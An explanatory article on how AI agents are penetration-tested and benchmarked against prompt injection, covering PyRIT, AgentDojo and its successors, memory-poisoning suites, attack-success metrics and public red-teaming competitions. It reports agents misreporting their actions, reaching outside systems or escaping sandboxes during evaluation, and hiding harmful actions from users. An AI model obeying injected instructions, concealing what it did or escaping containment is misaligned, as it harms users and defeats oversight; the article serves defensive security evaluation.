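The scope of a web test is usually a list of addresses, applications and user accounts. For an agent, Huang lists the control system that chooses its actions, its knowledge base, its goals and instructions, its connections to outside systems, and any communication with other agents. In its reading of the Guide, the security company Snyk also stresses that testing covers this whole environment, not just the model's inputs and outputs.

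The ordinary software around the agent also needs testing. According to Huang, testers can reuse what they know about input validation, authentication, access rights, networks and third-party libraries. But Huang puts traditional application testing outside the Guide's focus, so a client who ordered only the Guide's tests could miss a simple flaw. The consulting firm Milliman describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026 through SQL injection, an attack that web testers have long looked for. In under two hours, the agent took 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users.

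The scope of a test is complicated by outside services, because the agent's owner can't authorise an attack on somebody else's mail or payment service. Web testers have the same problem with hosting companies, but an agent may connect to many more outside services and chooses among them as it works. Testers can substitute an imitation service that returns hostile data. They also need to map which tools the agent can trigger, using its code or its logs. Huang considers tracing these downstream actions essential to a full test and its most complex part, because no generic method covers every kind of tool.

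The client also has to decide how much the tester is told and can access. A web tester may start with no inside information, with an ordinary user's account, or with the source code. Many of Huang's tests assume a great deal of access, because testers change the agent's task queue, put false entries in its memory, tamper with its logs or alter its training data. A tester who could only send the agent email couldn't do any of these directly.

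Deep access helps a tester learn what would happen if another defence had already failed, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely an outsider is to get that far. If a tester edits the agent's memory and the agent then pays the wrong account, the test has shown that the agent acts on its memory without verifying it. The tester needs a separate test to find out whether an outsider could get a false entry into that memory.

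In most web tests, the assumed attacker sends requests to the application, but someone who uses indirect prompt injection against an agent may never contact it. Huang's tests also involve insiders who misuse the agent's rights, an already compromised agent that other agents trust, and tampered components from suppliers. In some tests, the attacker adapts to the agent's responses. An agent might resist every malicious email from a stranger and still obey a message forged to look like it came from another agent, so a test result means little unless the report specifies the attacker.

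### What counts as a finding

A web tester can often prove a flaw by displaying another customer's record. Proving a flaw in an agent can be harder, because the harmful action may be of a type the agent is authorised to take. For example, if an agent's job is to pay invoices, a payment is a finding only if it goes to the wrong payee. Testers and the client therefore need to agree beforehand on outcomes that must never happen, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the contract. Huang mostly asks testers to "assess" or "evaluate" behaviour and sets no numerical pass marks, so they have to write these criteria themselves.

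The log of tool calls and the state of the mailbox or ledger afterwards are more reliable evidence of what an agent did than anything it writes. An agent can report that it has sent a file when it hasn't, or write a refusal after it has already called the tool.

An agent's behaviour varies between attempts, so testers must also decide how often to repeat an attack, whereas one or two attempts are enough for most web flaws. Huang told the software security company ReversingLabs that standard testing would miss some harmful actions because of this variation, but the Guide doesn't specify a number of repeats. The right number depends on how rare a successful attack can be and still matter to the client. If an attack works one time in fifty and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of missing it. Fifty attempts would still miss it 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈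 0.36), and the tester would need 149 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

An attack that succeeds once counts as a finding, because one forged payment proves that forged payments are possible. Repeating the attack shows how often it works and therefore how urgent the problem is, so "three of 50 attempts" is more useful in a report than "vulnerable".

Huang suggests that testers agree on quantitative metrics and gives four examples: the share of attempts that succeed, the time defenders take to detect and block unauthorised access, the time they take to contain a vulnerability, and the number of malicious actions they miss.

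### What the report must record

Another tester can reproduce a typical web finding with the request, the account and the version of the application. Reproducing an agent finding takes much more information, so the report should give the model and its version, its settings, the developer's instructions, the available tools and their permissions, the contents of memory, the planted material, the number of attempts and the full sequence of tool calls. A change in any of these may change what the agent does. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider may also alter or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly, even with a complete record.

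AWS recommends keeping test scenarios, results and the progress of fixes in versioned storage, and linking each finding to the organisation's compliance controls. Versioning is particularly useful after a fix, because a retest is informative only if testers know they are running the same scenario.

Detailed records can themselves expose sensitive data. Huang wants logs that investigators can follow but that leave such data out, which is difficult when the attack being recorded leaks a private file. Testers can avoid much of this conflict by filling the test system with invented data.

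### What PyRIT can and cannot test

Few clients will pay for a tester to enter the same attack 149 times by hand, so testers automate the process. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assesses Microsoft's open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT) against the Guide. PyRIT takes attack prompts from a dataset, sends them to a target, scores the replies and stores the exchange. It can also use a second model to revise the attack after each reply.

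| Area | Coverage, by the Alliance's estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Core red-teaming tasks | 95% or more | An expert has to choose the attacks and interpret the results |
| Agent threats tested through prompts | 80% | PyRIT scores only text replies |
| Behaviour of the whole agent | 40% | PyRIT can't observe tool calls or the agent's internal state |
| Use in automated software pipelines | 90% | Users have to build the connection |
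| Reporting and visualisation | 30% | PyRIT has little of either built in |

These percentages rate the tool's features, not how often attacks succeed. The 40% rating matters most for agents. The Alliance gives the example of an agent that can call a financial system. PyRIT can prompt the agent to misuse that access, but it records only the agent's reply. If the invoice agent sent the money and then wrote a polite refusal, PyRIT could score the attack as a failure.

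Roles and memories in PyRIT tests are also simulated. In a test of role escalation, PyRIT tells the model it has been promoted and checks whether it refuses a privileged request. No actual permission changes, so the test measures how readily the model acts on a false claim about its role, but it doesn't test the system's access controls. The Alliance says users would have to connect PyRIT to the agent's own records or to simulated tools to test those controls.

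PyRIT attacks one target at a time, which rules out most tests of how agents mislead each other. It has no built-in way to detect gradual changes in behaviour over a long task, and no official library of attacks. It is not intended for testing network intrusion or authentication bypass. Users also have to spend time choosing models to write and score the attacks, because many established models refuse to write them.

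The Alliance connected PyRIT to GPT-4, which was already an old model in June 2026, and to Azure OpenAI services. Neither connection included the tools an agent works with. The assessment is therefore good evidence of what PyRIT can do, but not of how well current agents resist attack.

An appendix contains a test plan for memory poisoning and tool misuse, with twenty prompts for each. The Alliance wants "statistically significant data" from it and expects a well-guarded model to refuse more than 95% of the prompts and comply with fewer than 5%. With twenty prompts, one failure is already 5%, so only a perfect score passes. Even that would be weak evidence. If a model gave in to 14% of such attacks, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of refusing all twenty. (The figures printed after the plan illustrate the format of the output and are not results.)

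The plan's metrics distinguish compliance from ambiguous replies, but its automatic scorer records only whether the model refused, so a person would have to sort the replies that weren't refusals. All forty prompts are sent directly to the model, so the plan omits indirect prompt injection, which is how an outsider would most likely attack an agent that reads email.

PyRIT's record-keeping is much stronger. It logs every exchange automatically and can replay a stored conversation, which the Alliance calls "exact reproduction". The replay is exact only for the attacker's messages, because the model may answer them differently the next time.

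### A published engagement

Companies rarely publish penetration-test reports, since a full report would show attackers where to start. Milliman summarises one exercise, in which the AI security company DeepKeep attacked an agent whose guardrail classified requests by topic. DeepKeep got past the guardrail in nearly every category of the OWASP taxonomy.

That is unsurprising, because a topic filter can stop an invoice agent from discussing politics, but a forged invoice is on topic. Milliman concludes that an agent needs guardrails at several points in its execution, and that red teaming should be a standard step before deployment. The advice about guardrails follows from the result. The advice about red teaming may also be sound, though it favours companies like DeepKeep that do red teaming.

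The result shows how broad the problem is but not how often each attack worked, which the agent's owner would need to know to decide what to fix first. It also supports a broad scope for penetration tests when considered with the McKinsey break-in. Testers who attacked only the guardrail would have missed McKinsey's SQL injection, and a conventional web test could easily have missed the weakness that DeepKeep found.

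### Why testers isolate the agent

If a test of the invoice agent succeeds against the live system, the company loses real money. Web testers have similar worries, so they often work on a copy of the site. An agent may also do something that neither the testers nor its user asked for. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that agents under evaluation at several AI companies reached outside systems in 2026.

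In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) adds that they apply especially to models that are not yet deployed or have reduced safeguards. Most of the technical controls would also suit a company testing an invoice agent.

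NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires and to run it on disposable infrastructure. They recommend limiting its network access, where possible, to a list of approved destinations, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. Operators should also be able to stop the agent quickly.

The agencies want the agent to receive clear instructions on the scope of its task and any rules of engagement. In a web test, those rules appear in an agreement between people. An agent may not follow them, so the network limits have to work even if it ignores every instruction. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A carelessly configured test environment is therefore a hazard, and Huang includes a check for whether an agent tries to escape its sandbox.

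Testers who use AI to carry out the attacks have to contain that AI as well as the agent they are testing. The agencies recommend using AI for red teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. This will matter more as testing becomes more automated. Huang expects future red-teaming agents to find vulnerabilities and write their own test cases.

The agencies also distinguish two kinds of failure in a test. If planted text makes the agent pay a forged invoice, they regard the payment as an instructed action, because an attacker directed it, and it belongs in the report as an ordinary finding. If the agent breaks out of the test environment without anyone telling it to, that is a "control incident", and the test should stop until the operators have checked and strengthened the containment.

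Isolation makes a test less realistic. A dummy payment service may lack the real bank's fraud checks, which would make an attack look more damaging than it would be. No finance staff are watching the copy, so the test can't show whether anyone would respond to an alert. Testers can fill some of these gaps by running a drill for the staff or, with the client's prior approval, taking a few harmless actions on the live system.

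### What a clean report means

When no attack succeeds, the client learns that these testers, with this much time and access, did not achieve the agreed goals against this version of the agent. Easy attacks of the kinds they tried are then unlikely to exist, since an attack that works half the time has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row. But the agent may still be vulnerable to attacks that succeed more rarely, attacks that nobody tried, or attackers who start with more access than the testers had. If the testers used a tool that reads only text replies, the agent may also have taken harmful actions that the tool missed.

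A clean report on an agent also goes out of date sooner than one on a website. A website's behaviour changes mainly when someone changes its software or settings, but an agent may behave differently because the provider has updated the model or because its memory has gained new notes. Huang therefore recommends testing both before and after deployment, and the Cloud Security Alliance wants red teaming to be continuous. Few companies could pay for a full engagement after every change, but they can save the attacks from the last engagement and rerun them automatically.

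## Test suites for agents

A company can rerun saved attacks to find out whether its own agent has got worse. To compare its agent with someone else's, it needs a test suite, which gives both agents the same tasks and attacks. Code usually does the scoring, so a run is cheap. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of a full run on GPT-4o at about $35. But a suite tests the agent in an invented office with invented permissions, so a good score is better evidence about the model and its defences than about any company's installation.

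### How AgentDojo works

The usual design for these suites comes from AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in June 2024. In its banking tests, the environment is a simulated bank with invented accounts and files. The agent gets 11 tools, including ones for reading files and sending money, and each tool reads or changes the simulated data much as a real one would. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill saved in a file. An attacker goal is something the user wouldn't want, such as a transfer to the attacker's account.

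AgentDojo's simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider might control the text, such as in the body of a bill. Before each run, AgentDojo fills them with instructions that serve the attacker's goal. Every user task comes with a list of tool calls that would solve it, and AgentDojo uses this list to put the hostile text where the agent will have to read it. Otherwise, an agent could look secure only because it never opened the file containing the attack.

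When the agent stops, two short programs inspect its answer and the changes in the data. One checks whether the agent paid the bill, and the other checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The pairing comes from an earlier suite, InjecAgent, which gives the model a single prepared tool output. In AgentDojo, the agent has to choose its own tools and complete the task.

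| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (work chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Pairing user tasks with attack goals turns 124 tasks and goals into 629 cases, so the cases are not independent. An agent that easily falls for one Workspace goal can have it counted against it 40 times, once for each user task. The environments also differ a great deal. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, where outsiders control much of the text the agent reads, while one of the travel goals never succeeded.

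### Why one measure isn't enough

Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- Usefulness without attack ("benign utility" in the paper) is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent still completes the user's task, without adversarial side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

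Later papers sometimes drop the condition about side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, counts any completed user task and notes that the measures can then overlap. For example, an agent could pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker.

Of the ten models in the original tests, Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate, just under 1%, but it completed only 25% of the user tasks when there was no attack. GPT-4o completed 69% and had an attack success rate of 48%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task just as they fail at the user's. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is both secure and useful.

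Two of the defences tested on GPT-4o show why a test suite should measure how many tasks an agent completes under attack, as well as how often attacks succeed. A detector stops the agent when it flags a possible injection, and a tool filter makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data. Attacks succeeded about 8% of the time with either defence. However, the agent with the detector completed 41% of tasks without an attack and only 21% under attack, while the agent with the tool filter completed 73% and 56%. An attacker who can't make the agent with the detector follow injected instructions can still stop it from working by planting text that sets off the detector.

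### What NIST's fork added

In February 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) published *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a separately developed copy, or fork, of AgentDojo's code. The institute used it for its experiments on agent hijacking.

The fork connects AgentDojo to Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's general framework for evaluating models. It fixes bugs and removes some low-quality tasks. It also adds attacker goals involving bulk data theft to the Workspace environment, and adds a terminal environment that tests whether an attacker can get the agent to run malicious code. The terminal environment is important because none of the four original environments covered the commands that coding agents routinely run.

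AgentDojo's maintainers merged the data-theft goals and most of the bug fixes into the original. *SecOPD* reports that AgentDojo had 949 cases by version 1.2.1. All the growth was in Workspace, which went from 240 cases to 560, or from 38% of the total to 59%. Slack, where attacks on GPT-4o worked so often, fell from 17% to 11%. An overall attack success rate could therefore fall between versions even if no agent improved.

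### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticises AgentDojo's user tasks because, by its count, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan in response to something it reads. AgentDojo's simulated data also rarely contains legitimate instructions. A defence can therefore score well by fixing the plan at the start and ignoring all later instructions. In real work, an agent with this defence would get stuck when it reached a checkout page with an instruction to enter a code from an email.

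AgentDyn combines 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals into 560 cases across shopping, GitHub and daily life. Tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as in AgentDojo, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. Li and colleagues tested 12 models and 10 defences. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attack success rate |
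|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| PromptGuard2 | Discards a tool's output if it detects an injection | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | Also filters tool outputs | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL refused nearly everything in Li and colleagues' test suite and completed none of the user tasks. On AgentDojo, its attack success rate was also 0%, but it completed about 54% of user tasks. The zero completion rate is weaker evidence against CaMeL because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that require replanning, which CaMeL prevents. CaMeL might still be useful to a company whose agent does the same few jobs every day.

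Hao Li, the first-named author, also helped create PIGuard and DRIFT, so the poor scores for those two are not a rival's verdict.

AgentDyn probably makes agents look less safe than they would be in use, because Li and colleagues told them to finish tasks without asking the user for confirmation. The agents had kept stopping to ask, which counted as failing the task. Having a manager approve each payment is one of the simplest protections an agent can have, and AgentDyn's scores don't account for it.

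### Tool descriptions and memory

In AgentDojo, the hostile text is in tool outputs. Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside server offer tools along with descriptions of what they do. *MCPTox* (2025) covers attacks that put malicious instructions in a tool's description. The model reads the description before it calls any tool, so a defence that inspects only tool outputs would miss these attacks.

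*MCPTox* and *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) both use real servers instead of simulated ones, and *MCP-SafetyBench* measures both task success and attack success on multi-step tasks. Real servers make a test more realistic, but their operators can change them between runs. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) instead runs its own tool servers, with three scenarios and three families of attack. Its main experiment consisted of 2,592 attempts on four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and its attack success rate covers only the runs that its checking software completed. That rate will be biased if successful attacks crash runs more or less often than failed ones do.

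Memory adds a delay between the attack and the harm. An agent might read a hostile email on Monday, do nothing wrong, and save a note that leads it to pay the wrong account a week later. AgentDojo would record Monday's attack as a failure because it tests one session at a time. MPBench, the suite in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), checks separately whether the hostile text gets into memory and what happens when the agent retrieves it later. Developers can use the separate results to decide whether to work on what the agent saves or how it uses its notes. The experiments used two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B.

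*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of AgentDojo's creators, measured attack success rates of up to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% for GPT-5-mini when the harm was due in the hundredth session. These worst-case figures are the highest rates across several memory designs without defences, and the attacks adapted to their target.

*MemPoison* (2026) adds a route from one agent to another. It starts from 100 situations and varies each by three levels of difficulty and three routes into memory (the user, a tool or another agent), which gives 900 prototypes. Its analysis groups related cases into families so that near-identical wordings aren't counted as independent evidence, a safeguard that AgentDojo's overall rate lacks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a still newer suite, uses only sandboxed tasks, synthetic histories and locally hosted memory, so it doesn't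 show how often such attacks would work on a product with real users either.

### StakeBench and who is harmed

StakeBench, from *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), records who is harmed when an attack succeeds. An attack success rate doesn't show this. In the tests, an agent controls a web browser on the user's behalf in a working copy of an online shop. The suite has 12 kinds of harm. Some fall on the user, such as an unwanted purchase or a leaked address. Others fall on a seller, such as a malicious cancellation, or on the shopping platform.

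Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates, 13 of them indirect, and applied each to 12 product categories to get 264 cases. In the indirect attacks, the attacker can change only what a reviewer or seller could change on a real site, such as reviews, ratings and product details. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier suite for web agents, was also a response to tests that gave the attacker too much power.

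The experiments covered two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three runs of every case made 3,168 runs in total. Indirect attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised attack success by 27 percentage points on NanoBrowser but by only one point on BrowserUse, so knowing only the model or only the surrounding software was not enough to predict the effect.

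| Party harmed | Attack success, NanoBrowser | Attack success, BrowserUse | User's task disrupted, NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted, BrowserUse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50% | 50% | 19% | 19% |
| Seller | 60% | 57% | 35% | 39% |
| Platform | 48% | 46% | 35% | 35% |

Attacks on users worked about half the time and seldom disrupted the shopping. A customer who receives the right order has little reason to suspect that the agent also gave away their address. A company that monitored only whether its agent finished its tasks would miss most of these attacks.

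The gap between sellers and users is weaker evidence because it depends on six indirect templates for each group, and the seller templates may have been more persuasive. The platform row partly reflects how Wang and colleagues labelled the templates. They assigned at least one platform harm to every indirect template aimed at a user or seller, which guarantees their conclusion that one successful attack usually harms more than one party.

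Attack success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. In one set of tests, the planted text was meant to get the agent to buy a particular product. The attack worked 71% of the time on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser when the product was the kind the user wanted, but only 31% and 28% when it was another kind. A suite of mild, plausible attacks will therefore produce higher success rates than a suite of outrageous demands.

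Less capable agents looked safer here too. In one purchase attack, BrowserUse was fooled in 71% of runs when it started from the shop's homepage and in 97% when it started at the planted text. The records suggest that it often failed before it reached the text. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates are closer to a lower bound on the risk to a more capable agent, which is reasonable if that agent isn't also harder to fool.

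### Scoring by code or by model

AgentDojo's checks are ordinary code, so the same result always gets the same verdict. Some other suites use a language model as the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against this because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

Checks written in code can still be wrong. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found AgentDojo cases in which the hostile text replaces the items and amounts on a bill the agent has to pay, so no agent could pay it correctly. In another task, the agent has to send someone a summary, and the check requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and another message to the same person fails. Fixing such faults raised GPT-4o's measured usefulness under attack from 61% to 72%, so the faults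 had accounted for 11 percentage points of the apparent damage.

They found a much larger error in another suite, Agent Security Bench. The suite added the attacker's tools to the set the agent had selected, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. Once the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. An agent could also get a perfect usefulness score by calling every available tool.

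Most checks record only success or failure. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, criticises such checks as coarse and reports that four of the five suites it examined rely mainly on them. For example, in AgentDojo's travel goal with the 0% success rate, the attacker wants the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal information. GPT-4o often did one of the two, which would still harm the user but counts as a failed attack. Checks written in code also detect only the harm their author anticipated. If the agent leaks a different file from the one in the attacker's goal, the check may record nothing.

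A model can judge things that are hard to express in code, such as whether an attack "materially disrupted" a shopping trip. StakeBench uses GPT-5 for this. Wang and colleagues had people label a random half of the runs, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 91% of attack-success labels and 90% of disruption labels. That is good agreement, but the two browser agents' average attack success rates differ by only two percentage points, and the rates for sellers and users differ by six to ten. Errors spread evenly over all the runs would not affect these comparisons much. But if GPT-5 applied a looser standard to one group than another, its errors could account for much of the difference.

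The judge's evidence can also be unreliable. The judge reads a record of the run, which may include the planted text. The StakeBench repository also allows the "final state" in that record to be either the last web page or the agent's own summary, which may be false. The judge flags uncertain cases for human review, but this misses wrong labels given with high confidence. Judges are most useful for harms that don't appear in any ledger or log, provided that people check a sample of the labels.

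### How suites age

A test suite stops being informative when everyone scores close to the limit. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached that point on AgentDojo with a simple filter, a second model that rewrites each tool output to remove suspicious instructions. With the filter, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 0% and still completed 74% of user tasks when there was no attack. The researchers then tried stronger attacks on the Slack tasks, including some adapted to the filter, and 30% succeeded.

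A filter can keep attack success near zero on a test suite even if its model wasn't trained on the suite. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used older models whose training data ended before AgentDojo came out, attack success stayed near zero. AgentDojo's standard attacks seem easy for models to recognise.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write new attacks and revise them according to whether they worked. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, remained effective. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said than when the user had named the action. Since people delegate work to avoid spelling it out, a test suite whose requests all name the action can understate the danger.

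Debenedetti and colleagues expected fixed attacks to become outdated and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new ones. Many researchers still use the attack that came with it, as *SecOPD* does two years later. *SecPO* (2026), another paper on training models against injection, starts with the same attack but adds adaptive attacks on 80 pairs of tasks and also reports results from AgentDyn and a third suite, DTap.

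Even results without any defence can be hard to compare. Debenedetti and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's user tasks without an attack, while Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 83%. The suite had grown to 949 cases in the meantime, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues have since released their own corrected version. An AgentDojo score is therefore of little use without the suite's version, the attack and the model's date.

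Developers can also train models against a suite, since its tasks and attacks are usually public. Training a model to recognise one well-known wording, rather than to resist injections in general, improves its score much more than its security. Li and colleagues believe that newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, have probably seen the common attack templates in training. AgentDojo's standard attack, used on AgentDyn's tasks, succeeded only 0.4% of the time against GPT-5-mini, 0.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% against GPT-5.1.

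But when Li and colleagues wrote new attacks by hand to suit each scenario, the success rates rose only to 2.1%, 3% and 5.6%. They should have risen much more if the models had merely memorised the template, so some of the improvement is probably real, although Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models. Such scores can also be very misleading. GPT-5-mini resisted nearly every attack in AgentDyn, but Das and colleagues' memory attacks succeeded against it up to 85% of the time.

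## Attack success rate and how to read it

The attack success rate is the number of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, divided by the total number of attempts.

Testers count very different things as attempts and successes. An attempt may be a single message, a long conversation or one run of an agent on a prepared task, and success may mean getting the agent to send a harmless email or steal a database. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the tester samples cases. A tester can therefore get a different rate for the same model by changing any of the other four factors.

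### What goes in the denominator

Published studies use "attack success rate" for both the share of attempts that work and the share of attack goals achieved at least once. Suppose a tester lists ten things that an invoice agent must never do and sends it 20 hostile emails aimed at each. Five of the 200 emails get the agent to pay the wrong account, and three get it to forward a contract. The success rate is 4% if the tester counts emails, but 20% if the tester counts goals, because the agent did two of the ten forbidden things.

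*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses jailbreaks to show how much the number of attempts affects attack success rate. One published comparison reported 89% success for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one, but the new method had 392 attempts at each goal and the established one had only one. With 392 independent attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98).

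Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to an older model, Llama 2, set to produce unusually random output. When they allowed 50 tries per request and counted any success, the rate was 83%. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Most of that method's apparent success may therefore have been achievable just by repeating the request.

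### Fixed attacks and adapted attacks

In January 2025 the body now called CAISI published experiments on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model is out of date, but the experiments are still the clearest demonstration of how much an attack success rate depends on the choice of attack.

CAISI ran the tests in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, where this model had been among the best at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, so an attack couldn't score well just because its wording suited the practice tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's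 other three environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

The 11% correctly measured how well old attacks worked on a new model, but it was a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do, because such an attacker would write new attacks.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In a second experiment, CAISI tested five goals, ranging from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some goals succeeded far more often and others far less. Running a malicious program was both easy to achieve and very harmful. Stealing files succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason.

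### Two public competitions

Competitions avoid the problem of stale attacks by paying people to invent new ones. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the two largest competitions with full results available on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena.

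| | First competition | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | 2025 | March 2026 |
| Length | About a month | Three weeks |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results by model |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
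| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the first competition, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for example by leaking private records or taking forbidden actions. Automated judges ruled first, and human experts heard appeals. Participants eventually succeeded against every model in every scenario. The average success rate was 12.7%, but indirect attacks succeeded far more often (27.1%) than direct ones (5.7%). The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

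However, 62,000 successes out of 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%, not 12.7%. Zou and colleagues divide by user sessions, and one session can contain several messages, which probably explains most of the difference. The summary of a talk by Zou, the lead author, in *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives one violation per 25 chats, or 4%, and in the same passage a success rate of 100%, which is measured by scenario. All four figures describe essentially the same competition.

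The second competition had a stricter definition of success. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of a normal-looking summary for the user. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its reply. Both checks applied in 32 of the 41 scenarios. Seven used only the program's check, so an attack there could succeed even if the reply revealed it.

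Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it, and the concealment requirement lowered some models' rates more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed it only about 24% of the time, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate was therefore about 17 times Opus's with the concealment requirement, but only about eight times without it. Both comparisons matter to a company because if an agent discloses a fraudulent payment, someone has a chance to contact the bank.

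The success rate again depends heavily on the denominator. Participants could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The 8,648 successes are 12.8% of those submissions but only 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

The competition was designed to make comparisons between its 13 models reasonably fair. Participants saw the models under random names, most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the order of the models stayed largely the same throughout. However, three models couldn't process images and so skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with an attack success rate of 16.2%. Most models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it on.

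In a follow-up test, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model that could handle them. Opus 4.5 was again the hardest to break, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45%, was no longer the easiest, because Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) had higher rates.

### Newer models

Gray Swan planned to update these results every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). This keeps the test difficult, but it also means that a falling attack success rate across rounds doesn't show progress.

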